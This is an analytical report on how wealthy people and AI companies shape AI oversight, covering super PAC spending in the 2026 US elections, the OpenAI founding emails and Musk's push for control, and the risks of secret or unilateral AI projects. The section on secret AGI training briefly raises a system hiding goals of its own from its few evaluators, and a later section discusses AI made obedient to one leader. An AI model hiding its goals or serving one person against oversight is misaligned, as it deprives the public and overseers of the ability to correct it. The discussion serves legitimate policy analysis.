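### Andreessen's meetings in Washington

Marc Andreessen has given the best direct evidence that expecting to be left out can turn a rich person against AI rules. He and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in start-ups. On the podcast *Honestly* in December 2024, and in an interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times a month later, Andreessen described meeting senior White House staff in May 2024. By his account, they told him that two or three large companies would develop AI under close government control, and that funding AI start-ups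 was pointless.

Andreessen says he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public. He says the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do it again. He and Horowitz left having decided to support Donald Trump.

If the account is accurate, the rules themselves would have excluded him. That would have given him a reason to fight the limit on how many companies could take part, but not necessarily any safety tests.

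Andreessen's account is hard to check because he named no officials in these interviews, and the one other participant he identified, Horowitz, has the same financial interest. The Biden administration's published policy also weighs against it. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to promote competition. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting models that developers release for anyone to download, at least until there was better evidence of danger.

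Officials may say things in private that they wouldn't publish. They may also have been predicting that only two or three companies could afford to build the most advanced models, and listeners may have thought they planned to allow only two or three. Both sides could then be honest and still disagree about what was said.

A full transcript of the meetings wouldn't settle why Andreessen changed sides. When he and Horowitz explained their support for Trump in July 2024, they also complained about cryptocurrency policy and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which Andreessen presented as the final straw. He already opposed slowing AI before the meetings, having published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* seven months earlier. Horowitz attended the same meetings, yet in October 2024 he announced a large donation in support of Kamala Harris, a personal friend.

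Andreessen's later donations are better evidence of his motives. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, which also ended the supposed plan to confine AI to a few companies. If Andreessen had objected only to being shut out, he could have stopped there, but he gave $12.5 million to a campaign against stricter AI regulation in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Fear of exclusion may well have influenced whom he supported in 2024, but profit and a long-standing belief in rapid progress better explain his donations since.

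### Who paid for the super PACs?

Andreessen's money went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans, and one for candidates who favour data centres. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

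The network wants a single national framework for AI that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the backers' argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China. A national framework could be strict, but Congress had not passed one, so overriding state laws first would have left developers with few rules.

According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that adds up federal election filings, the network raised $80.8 million. About $75 million came from four people. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

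Meta, which owns Facebook, has concentrated on state elections, and the obvious explanation is profit. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists $65 million in two Meta committees that were still inactive in June 2026, and $1.9 million spent through two others. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a Meta-backed group spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where the company has data centres and officials have argued over whether to regulate them.

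The main rival network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had forbidden the use of this money to influence federal elections (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*), though many journalists had assumed it would pay for election advertising. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns.

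Citation Needed's *Public First* lists about $3.2 million in direct donations from Anthropic's staff to the super PACs, including $1 million from Dario Amodei and $400,000 from the safety researcher Jan Leike.

| Network | What it wants | Largest known donors | Donations in filings | Spent on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $80.8 million | $37.6 million in 50 federal races |
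| Meta's groups | State officials friendly to the industry | Meta | At least $65 million | $1.9 million by June 2026 |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic staff, Public First Action | $12.9 million | $23.3 million in 14 federal races |

Public First's spending exceeds its listed donations by more than $10 million, so the tracker's record of its income is incomplete. Both networks also claim to have raised far more than their super PACs have reported. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action claimed more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Outsiders cannot check how much each donor gave toward either total.

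The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance laws, found in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 elections. The total includes money from both opponents and supporters of regulation, since it covers donors linked to OpenAI and to Anthropic.

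The four big donors to Leading the Future and Meta's two dormant committees account for about $140 million in identifiable gifts, compared with about $23 million from Anthropic and its staff. Spending on candidates was much closer. In late June, Rogelberg reported a count in which groups favouring safety rules had spent more, at nearly $28 million against $22 million. Leading the Future's side had more money but left much of it unspent.

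Filings also show little about where the money went. According to Birnbaum (2026), the Campaign Legal Center has complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's two party arms sent more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence.

The known donors are technology insiders, not the powerful outsiders one would expect if exclusion drove the opposition to AI rules. Brockman helped found OpenAI, and Andreessen and Horowitz have put billions of dollars into technology companies. NOTUS (2026) also lists the venture capitalists Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Profit would explain this group's opposition well, though some of them sincerely believe that regulation would let China win. People who feel left out might give through nonprofits that hide their names, but there is no sign of this so far.

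Profit explains the other side less well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, which suggests they act out of conviction, though critics say the company wants rules that would suit its business. Both could be true. But Leike's $400,000 gift could hardly raise the value of his own shares by more than he gave, so conviction better explains gifts like his.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

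Leading the Future aimed almost all its attack spending at Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York's state assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Bores had worked for the data company Palantir and left over its contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

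In 2026 Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the party's June primary would effectively decide the winner. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. The Public First network spent $13.2 million for him, more than half of its spending that year. Other groups that favour safety rules brought his total support from AI-related super PACs to about $19 million.

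Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote, helped by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York.

Leading the Future defeated its main target, but the congressman it got instead, Lasher, has much the same policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

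Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that the attack had backfired. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. He also noted that the network didn't celebrate the result. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

This is suggestive, but Lasher was the favourite anyway, Calvin's side had spent heavily on Bores, and candidates often rise in the polls as an election approaches. The attack attracted $19 million in supportive spending, and nobody can separate the attack's effect from that of the advertising it provoked.

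The campaign may also have been meant as a signal to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending partly serves this purpose. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who promotes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, and Public First's was that its allies can count on help. If a state legislator in Ohio dropped a bill after watching Bores lose, that would be a success for Leading the Future that doesn't show up in election results.

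Being left out of AI's benefits doesn't explain this fight well. The RAISE Act applies only to the largest developers and doesn't limit how many companies can build AI, so it doesn't shut out start-ups or their investors. It also doesn't require a long delay. Its opponents had more ordinary reasons to fight it, such as the cost of complying and the fear that other states would pass stricter versions. Some probably also believed that state laws would do harm.

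Bloomberg's role also fits the theory poorly. He made his fortune in financial data and isn't known mainly as an AI investor, yet he paid to elect a co-sponsor of an AI safety law, though his reasons may have had nothing to do with AI. A clearer counterexample is Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funds You Can Push Back, a super PAC that works mainly for AI regulation.

### What the money bought in November

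After the fight over Bores, the industry became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future still had $34 million available and was spending mostly on safe seats.

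AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The table combines results from that article and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). It covers competitive races in which one of the two main networks spent at least $250,000 and the outcome was clear soon after the vote.

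| Race | Network | What it paid for | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Both, on opposite sides | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer (Republican) | Leading the Future won |
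| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

Leading the Future won one of its four races and Public First won two of its four. Their overall win rates would look better but are not very informative, because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win, as White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

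The AI super PACs' most embarrassing loss was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her by more than four percentage points. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

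Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres.

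But the survey came from Guardrails Action, which campaigns for AI accountability, and respondents had to imagine knowing about a donation that most voters never hear of. AI groups rarely make clear who they are. Fortune (2026) reports that in the Illinois primaries in March, their advertisements and those of the cryptocurrency industry mostly promised to oppose Trump and support liberal policies. Voters may also dislike AI without basing their vote on it. In another survey, of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues.

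Party fortunes probably mattered more. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so anyone who had backed Republicans in close races would have done badly. Other wealthy people also did badly. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Musk's candidate lost in Texas and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races, although a proposed California tax on billionaires was trailing in the count. There is therefore good evidence that AI money won few competitive seats, but only weak evidence that it caused any losses outside South Carolina, where Andrews made the money an issue in her campaign.

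Wealthy actors can also obstruct oversight outside elections. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) describes how Trump ordered his administration in December 2025 to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them. The order was close to what Leading the Future wanted, and it came before the network had won any races. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry bought influence by giving heavily to Trump's inauguration. The donations and the order don't prove a bargain, since Trump may have wanted the policy anyway. But a few rich people with access to a president could plausibly achieve more than $37.6 million of spending on candidates would, and the public would have less chance to vote against the result.

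General political donations are also far larger than those labeled as AI-related. Landymore reports that Musk put more than $445 million into Republican campaigns before the midterms, over five times what all the AI super PACs spent. Most of that money had no declared connection with AI, so we can't infer from it what he wanted for AI, but any senator who writes an AI bill knows that Musk might fund the next campaign.

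### The AI leaders who asked to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to *AI leaders beg*, a December report by Axios. In November Amodei followed up with a plan for legislation.

The call is surprising because Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts that the heads of leading AI companies will strongly resist oversight. If they cared only about profit, they would also want to sell each new model as soon as it is ready.

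The race between developers helps explain their position, since each leader may prefer a limit on everyone but refuse to stop alone. In 2025, Amodei partly blamed investors for making a slowdown difficult, and a government rule would restrain them too.

The leading companies might also profit from a slowdown, because newcomers would have less chance to catch up. If the rules also made it expensive to enter the market, the leaders could charge more for longer. Andreessen says he feared this outcome in 2024, when he thought the government meant to protect a few large companies from competition.

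Supporters also give up nothing by making a statement unless a law follows, and the statement may please a public that distrusts the industry. OpenAI's position is particularly hard to read, because its chief executive backed the slowdown a year after its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to the main network opposing strict rules. Brockman gave as an individual, though, and he and the chief executive may disagree.

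Belief probably explains Amodei's call best, because he has warned about the dangers of AI for years and has given his own money to groups that want safeguards. The same is true of Musk, though he has more to gain from slowing his rivals. With Altman and Hassabis, it is harder to tell whether the motive is belief or the commercial advantage of a limit that binds everyone. Feeling left out of AI's benefits explains none of the four calls. A better test of their sincerity would be whether they supported a rule that hurt their own company more than its competitors, such as an order to delay a finished model while a rival's stayed on sale.

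## What could wealthy actors do on their own?

Campaign money works only if voters or politicians respond to it. A rich person who can't persuade them might act unilaterally, without the agreement of the others affected. For example, an investor shut out of the leading AI companies could start another one. A developer could move to a country with weaker rules, keep a project secret, or use AI to replace employees who might refuse to cooperate.

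### How fear of Google produced OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, the year before. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this email and dozens of others, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

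Altman and Musk's first response to Google having too much power was a plan to give that power to five rich people. Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where the right use wasn't obvious, Musk, Bill Gates, two other technology billionaires and Altman would decide. Musk replied, "Agree on all", but the five-person board was never created.

Musk's fear of DeepMind seems to have been real. In February 2016 he wrote privately that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had told his partners to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he put in $38 million.

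By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations would buy, and they discussed setting up a company. OpenAI's Greg Brockman reported that Musk insisted on owning 50% to 60% of it. Musk also wanted to appoint four directors, while his co-founders would get three seats. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control" but expected his influence to fall to 25% as the board grew.

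Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't trust this to happen. On 20 September they wrote to Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that he might keep it anyway. They reminded him that they had founded OpenAI to avoid an AI dictatorship, and told Altman they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

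The founders had run into a commitment problem, since nobody could have held Musk to his word once the company was succeeding.

In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought only his car company, Tesla, could pay for a serious rival. He left OpenAI's board that February, and in December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering without drastic change at 0%. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and launched ChatGPT in 2022. In March 2023 Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

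### What did Musk want?

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted the damages to go to a charitable trust and the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. The Decoder (2026) puts the sum at $134 billion. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The jury also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its staff to build a competitor, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

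Musk said he would appeal, and two other disputes continued into the autumn. xAI asked an appeals court in August to revive a trade-secrets suit against OpenAI that a judge had dismissed in June, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The company, now called SpaceXAI, is also pursuing OpenAI over its deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. A rich person can start a lawsuit alone, and it can take up a rival's time even if it fails. Goldman quotes a colleague who had long assumed that the lawsuit itself was the point in this case.

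Being left out of OpenAI's profits doesn't explain Musk's behaviour well. When he complained in October 2022 about its $20 billion valuation, Altman replied that OpenAI had offered him shares in 2019 and would still be happy to give him some. Shivon Zilis, who had been Musk's go-between with OpenAI, also remembered that he had declined the offer.

Musk's desire for control explains more of his behavior. He tried to get control of OpenAI, proposed Tesla as the alternative, and finally built his own company. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's founders saying he "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us". The founders had an obvious interest in describing him this way. A sincere fear of AI could also have led him to do the same things, because someone who thinks everybody else will misuse a technology has a reason to want control of it himself.

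Musk wrote most of these emails privately, which makes them better evidence than speeches. But they may be an incomplete record, because the two sides in a lawsuit chose which ones to release, and several exchanges end with a suggestion to talk by phone.

Musk's case suggests that offering shares may not win over people who feel left out. He had apparently turned down shares, and the renewed offer didn't stop him from founding a competitor or suing. He is only one person, though, and the offers came after he had lost the argument over control.

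OpenAI's founding was dangerous because it added another competitor to the race, not because its founders were trying to escape oversight. Altman's first email promised to "aggressively support all regulation". OpenAI started partly from distrust of Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and xAI followed, so a regulator now has more developers to restrain. Brockman argued in 2016 that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That might reduce the risk of one group gaining lasting control, but it might also make it harder for any developer to slow down.

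### Who else could afford a lab?

In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that the computers OpenAI needed next would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Seventeen months later Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, costs rise about eightyfold every five years.

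A training run is also only part of the expense. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. A person worth $2 billion might be able to pay for one attempt at a leading model, but not a second. Perhaps a few dozen people could fund a serious rival for several years, and even they would probably need other investors, who would want a say.

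Money doesn't immediately buy the other things a lab needs. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can supply. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. Researchers are scarce too. The day after OpenAI launched, it raised its founding staff's salaries by $100,000 each to protect them from rival offers.

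Following the leaders is much cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told Musk in 2018 that competitors could copy published advances almost immediately. A rich person could hire a small team to modify a model released for anyone to download. This could be dangerous if the model was capable enough and the team removed its safeguards, though it wouldn't give their employer control over AI's direction.

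### Moving to a lenient country

A developer facing strict rules could move its computers, staff or legal headquarters somewhere with looser ones. It would need a location with spare electricity, employees willing to move, and a continuing supply of chips. Large AI companies could do this most easily because they already operate in many countries, while a billionaire without a lab would have to build one first.

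A company can't necessarily escape the rules by moving. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that sell there, wherever they are based, and California's vetoed safety bill would have covered any qualifying developer doing business in the state. A company that left would have to comply anyway or give up those customers. Moving would therefore suit someone who doesn't need to sell anything, such as the 82-year-old founder who only wants treatments for ageing, though without customers he would have to pay for the whole project himself.

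His own government could also block chip exports or pursue him abroad. Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX from the Bahamas, partly because the rules there suited him. After it collapsed in November 2022, the Bahamian police arrested him at the request of the United States, and he was in American custody before the end of the year. A larger country that wanted the lab would be less likely to cooperate.

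The developer would also have to trust the host government. A government that promises light rules to attract a data centre can change those rules or seize the data centre once it is built. By then the owner would have given up the protection of his own country's courts.

Wealthy actors may gain more from threatening to leave a country than from leaving it. If a minister believes that a licensing law will drive away a $20 billion data centre, she may weaken the law before anyone moves.

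### Keeping a project secret

OpenAI's founders expected to become less open as their work advanced. In January 2016, three weeks after the public launch, Musk agreed when Sutskever wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that the leaders of whichever project first builds AGI will probably hide it for some months while using it to build something stronger. They would fear public anger, faster competition, and a government that might slow or shut down the project. The essay's guess is that developers usually announce a new ability three to nine months after achieving it.

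Secrecy is mainly an option for companies that already lead in AI, because a newcomer would attract attention by buying the chips. An established developer only has to hide what the computers in its data centre are doing.

The main danger is that very few people could spot a mistake. In the essay, a few dozen specialists judge whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials decides which of their warnings matter. If the system were hiding goals of its own, no outsider could tell.

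Keeping such a secret is hard. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid its work from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. The essay predicts that company leaders would tell the White House early, because a president already involved would treat an employee who leaked as a traitor. A developer could then have official approval while avoiding real oversight.

The essay proposes that developers publish test results and safety arguments for their most advanced systems, let employees criticise those arguments, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. Hostile groups would also learn more. The essay's author once opposed openness for fear of speeding up the race, but now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. One online critic replied that openness wouldn't change who decides the AI's goals. Outsiders might see a company's leaders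 or the president making the AI loyal to themselves but be unable to stop them.

### Replacing people who might refuse

During the 2017 dispute, Musk told his co-founders that their greatest power was their ability to leave. Brockman and Sutskever disagreed because they thought OpenAI would matter more than any individual in it once it was close to AGI.

Employees have sometimes had a great deal of power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days of his dismissal. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse military drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. Employees can use their power to support a leader or to oppose a leader's decision, so it doesn't always make AI safer, but it does mean that leaders need their consent.

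As Hadshar noted, a large enough AI workforce would remove that need. There would also be fewer people to report wrongdoing. This could happen without a plot if a company saved money by not replacing people who left.

A leader who deliberately set out to act without relying on other people would need AI that could do nearly every job and would obey him rather than the law or its developer's published rules. Only people who control a leading AI company or a government are likely to have such a system. A property billionaire would have to rent one from a developer, which could monitor his use and cut him off. Physical work is another limit, since data centres need electricians and guards, and chip factories need thousands of skilled workers. Acting without other people is therefore mostly a future option, and those who feel most excluded from AI would be the last to have it.

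### Why one person may be enough

These obstacles would stop most rich people, but some dangerous actions need only one person. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people could each do something that would affect everyone, and each honestly tries to judge whether it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefits. If anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even if all the others think the action is a mistake.

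The risk grows with the number of people. If each of *n* people independently has probability *p* of acting, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 20 billionaires each have an independent 5% chance of funding a lab that ignores safety rules, the chance that at least one of them does is 64%. The table gives other examples.

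| People able to act | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |

For the total risk from 20 people to stay at 5%, each person's chance of acting would have to be about 0.26%. High training costs therefore provide some protection, because they limit how many people could act. That number grows as copying gets cheaper.

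Real billionaires' decisions are correlated, because they read the same news, know each other and share advisers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misleadingly reassuring safety study comes out. If it does, each of the 20 has a 50% chance of funding the lab, and if it doesn't, none of them will. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of them funds it falls from 64% to about 10%. If the study does come out, though, about ten of them would fund the lab at the same time.

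Once one person acts, others may follow, because anyone who was holding back to avoid starting a race no longer has that reason. People may also act because they expect others to, as Altman did when he argued that somebody would build AI anyway. That expectation raises *p* for everyone before anyone has acted.

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish experiments that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and American physicists then published their own results. But from 1940 American scientists cooperated and withheld much of this research.

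Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share what they know and give weight to the others' judgement. A billionaire who learns that 19 equally informed people decided against funding a lab should suspect that he has missed something. This advice might help someone who means well, but it wouldn't stop a person who knowingly accepts the risk to others because he wants to live longer.

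The same calculation applies when one person can wreck something that needs everyone's cooperation. If a voluntary safety agreement collapses as soon as one of 20 developers breaks it, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the agreement has a 36% chance of surviving. A regulator can improve these odds by making the rule binding, so that one developer's refusal doesn't release all the others.

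### Why states have more options

Governments can restrain even very rich people. In November 2020, Chinese authorities halted the share sale of Jack Ma's company Ant Group, days after the billionaire publicly criticised financial regulators. The sale would have been the largest in history. Ma then largely disappeared from public view. American courts would make such treatment harder, and a billionaire with allies in the White House might have little to fear. But no private lab can operate for long if the government that controls its electricity, chips and buildings is determined to stop it.

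States can also act against projects in other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance. A country that gained sole control of superintelligence could overpower the rest, and if it lost control of the system, everyone might suffer. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project early, and large data centres are difficult to protect. They could start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

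Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. They recommend that countries make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a government would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it was finished, using uncertain intelligence. It might miss a real bid for dominance or mistake an ordinary commercial project for one. Like Fearon's declining country, it would be tempted to strike while it still could. If AI progress was fast, it might have only weeks to decide, and the country it attacked might retaliate.

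Secrecy makes this arrangement less stable, because the threat of sabotage deters only if rivals expect to find out about a project in time. Good spies could therefore help keep the peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their theory on incentives, and no government has yet tested it by openly attacking another country's AI project.

A billionaire's lab would be weak in such a conflict because it couldn't retaliate against a foreign government. It would depend on its own government for protection, and that government would probably get a lot of control over the lab in return. OpenAI's founders foresaw something similar. In July 2017 Brockman outlined OpenAI's future to Musk as a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)".

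## Would sharing the gains widely help, and who would pay?

Benefit-sharing is any arrangement that gives people outside the AI companies part of the gains from AI. In its broadest form, everyone on Earth would get a guaranteed share. Most arguments for such a guarantee are about what AI developers owe ordinary people. It might also reduce resistance to oversight from people who expect to miss out, but a billionaire may see it mainly as something he has to pay for.

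### Payment for a risk nobody agreed to

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence goes wrong, she could die along with everyone else, so fairness requires that she share in the benefits if it goes well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments should consider compensating people for being exposed to a risk, without waiting to see whether it harms them. Paying in advance matters most when people couldn't be compensated afterwards, for instance because they would be dead.

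American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that measure, fully compensating people for a 1% risk of death would cost $130,000 each, or $44 trillion for 340 million Americans, which is more than the country produces in a year. No AI company could pay that in advance, but a company could promise a share of the gains, which it would owe only if it succeeded.

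A girl in a village gains from new medicines only if they reach her, though a developer might reply that the chance of better medicine is enough compensation for the risks. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the benefits, could discourage useful experiments.

Their other argument is that sharing the benefits works as insurance. Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence first, and most people value their first million dollars more than their tenth. So before the outcome is known, they should want a scheme that moves some of the winners' gains to everyone else. The same applies to power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's.

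The argument that sharing the gains is a form of insurance works best on people who have no idea how they will fare. The founder of a leading AI company already has a good idea of how he will fare, and he needs the insurance less as he gets further ahead.

### Generosity at very low cost

Bostrom and colleagues also propose what they call epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. The main objection to many good things, such as ending poverty, is that they cost too much. They say the world should achieve these things once it is rich enough to do so with a tiny fraction of its resources.

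If an extremely rich country gave 0.1% of its income to foreigners instead of nothing, that could decide whether billions of people live well or in poverty, while the same share from a poor country makes little difference to anyone. Raising the rich country's share from 0.1% to 10% might matter much less than giving the first 0.1%.

In their 2018 example, everyone in the world gets $40,000 a year, paid for with 5% of world output. The table repeats the calculation with rough current figures of $120 trillion in world output and 8.3 billion people. The last column raises the payment to $52,000, which buys about what $40,000 bought in 2018.

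| | 2018 example | $40,000 today | Same buying power today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 7.6 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Yearly cost | $304 trillion | $332 trillion | $432 trillion |
| World output needed | $6,100 trillion | $6,600 trillion | $8,600 trillion |
| Actual world output | $81 trillion | $120 trillion | $120 trillion |
| Growth needed | 75-fold | 55-fold | 72-fold |

Inflation accounts for most of the world's apparent progress toward affording the payment. If the payment keeps its buying power, the economy still has to grow 72-fold (or about 40-fold, adjusting for lower prices in poor countries). Growing 72-fold would take about 145 years at 3% a year, 16 years at 30%, and a little over six if output doubled every year. Today, 5% of world output would give each person about $720 a year, or $2 a day.

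If the economy grew 72-fold and 5% of it were given away, the remaining 95% would still be 68 times as large as the whole economy is now. Giving away 5% is also not extraordinary. Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2018 that the ten richest Americans were giving at about twice that rate on average.

The argument requires whoever controls the wealth to care at least slightly about other people. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares a little about farm animals and allows factory farming while meat is expensive to produce any other way, but eventually discourages it as the country gets richer. A planner who didn't care about animals at all would never discourage it, however rich the country became.

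Past growth hasn't made governments more generous abroad. American foreign aid fell from more than 0.5% of national income in the early 1960s to less than 0.25% in 2024, although income per person more than tripled. Aid never reached zero, so the argument could still hold in a far richer world. But the United States could already have done much more for the world's poorest people at little cost, and chose not to.

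### Cash, shares or a public fund?

Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing the gains by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces those gains. They do not address how a government would raise the money.
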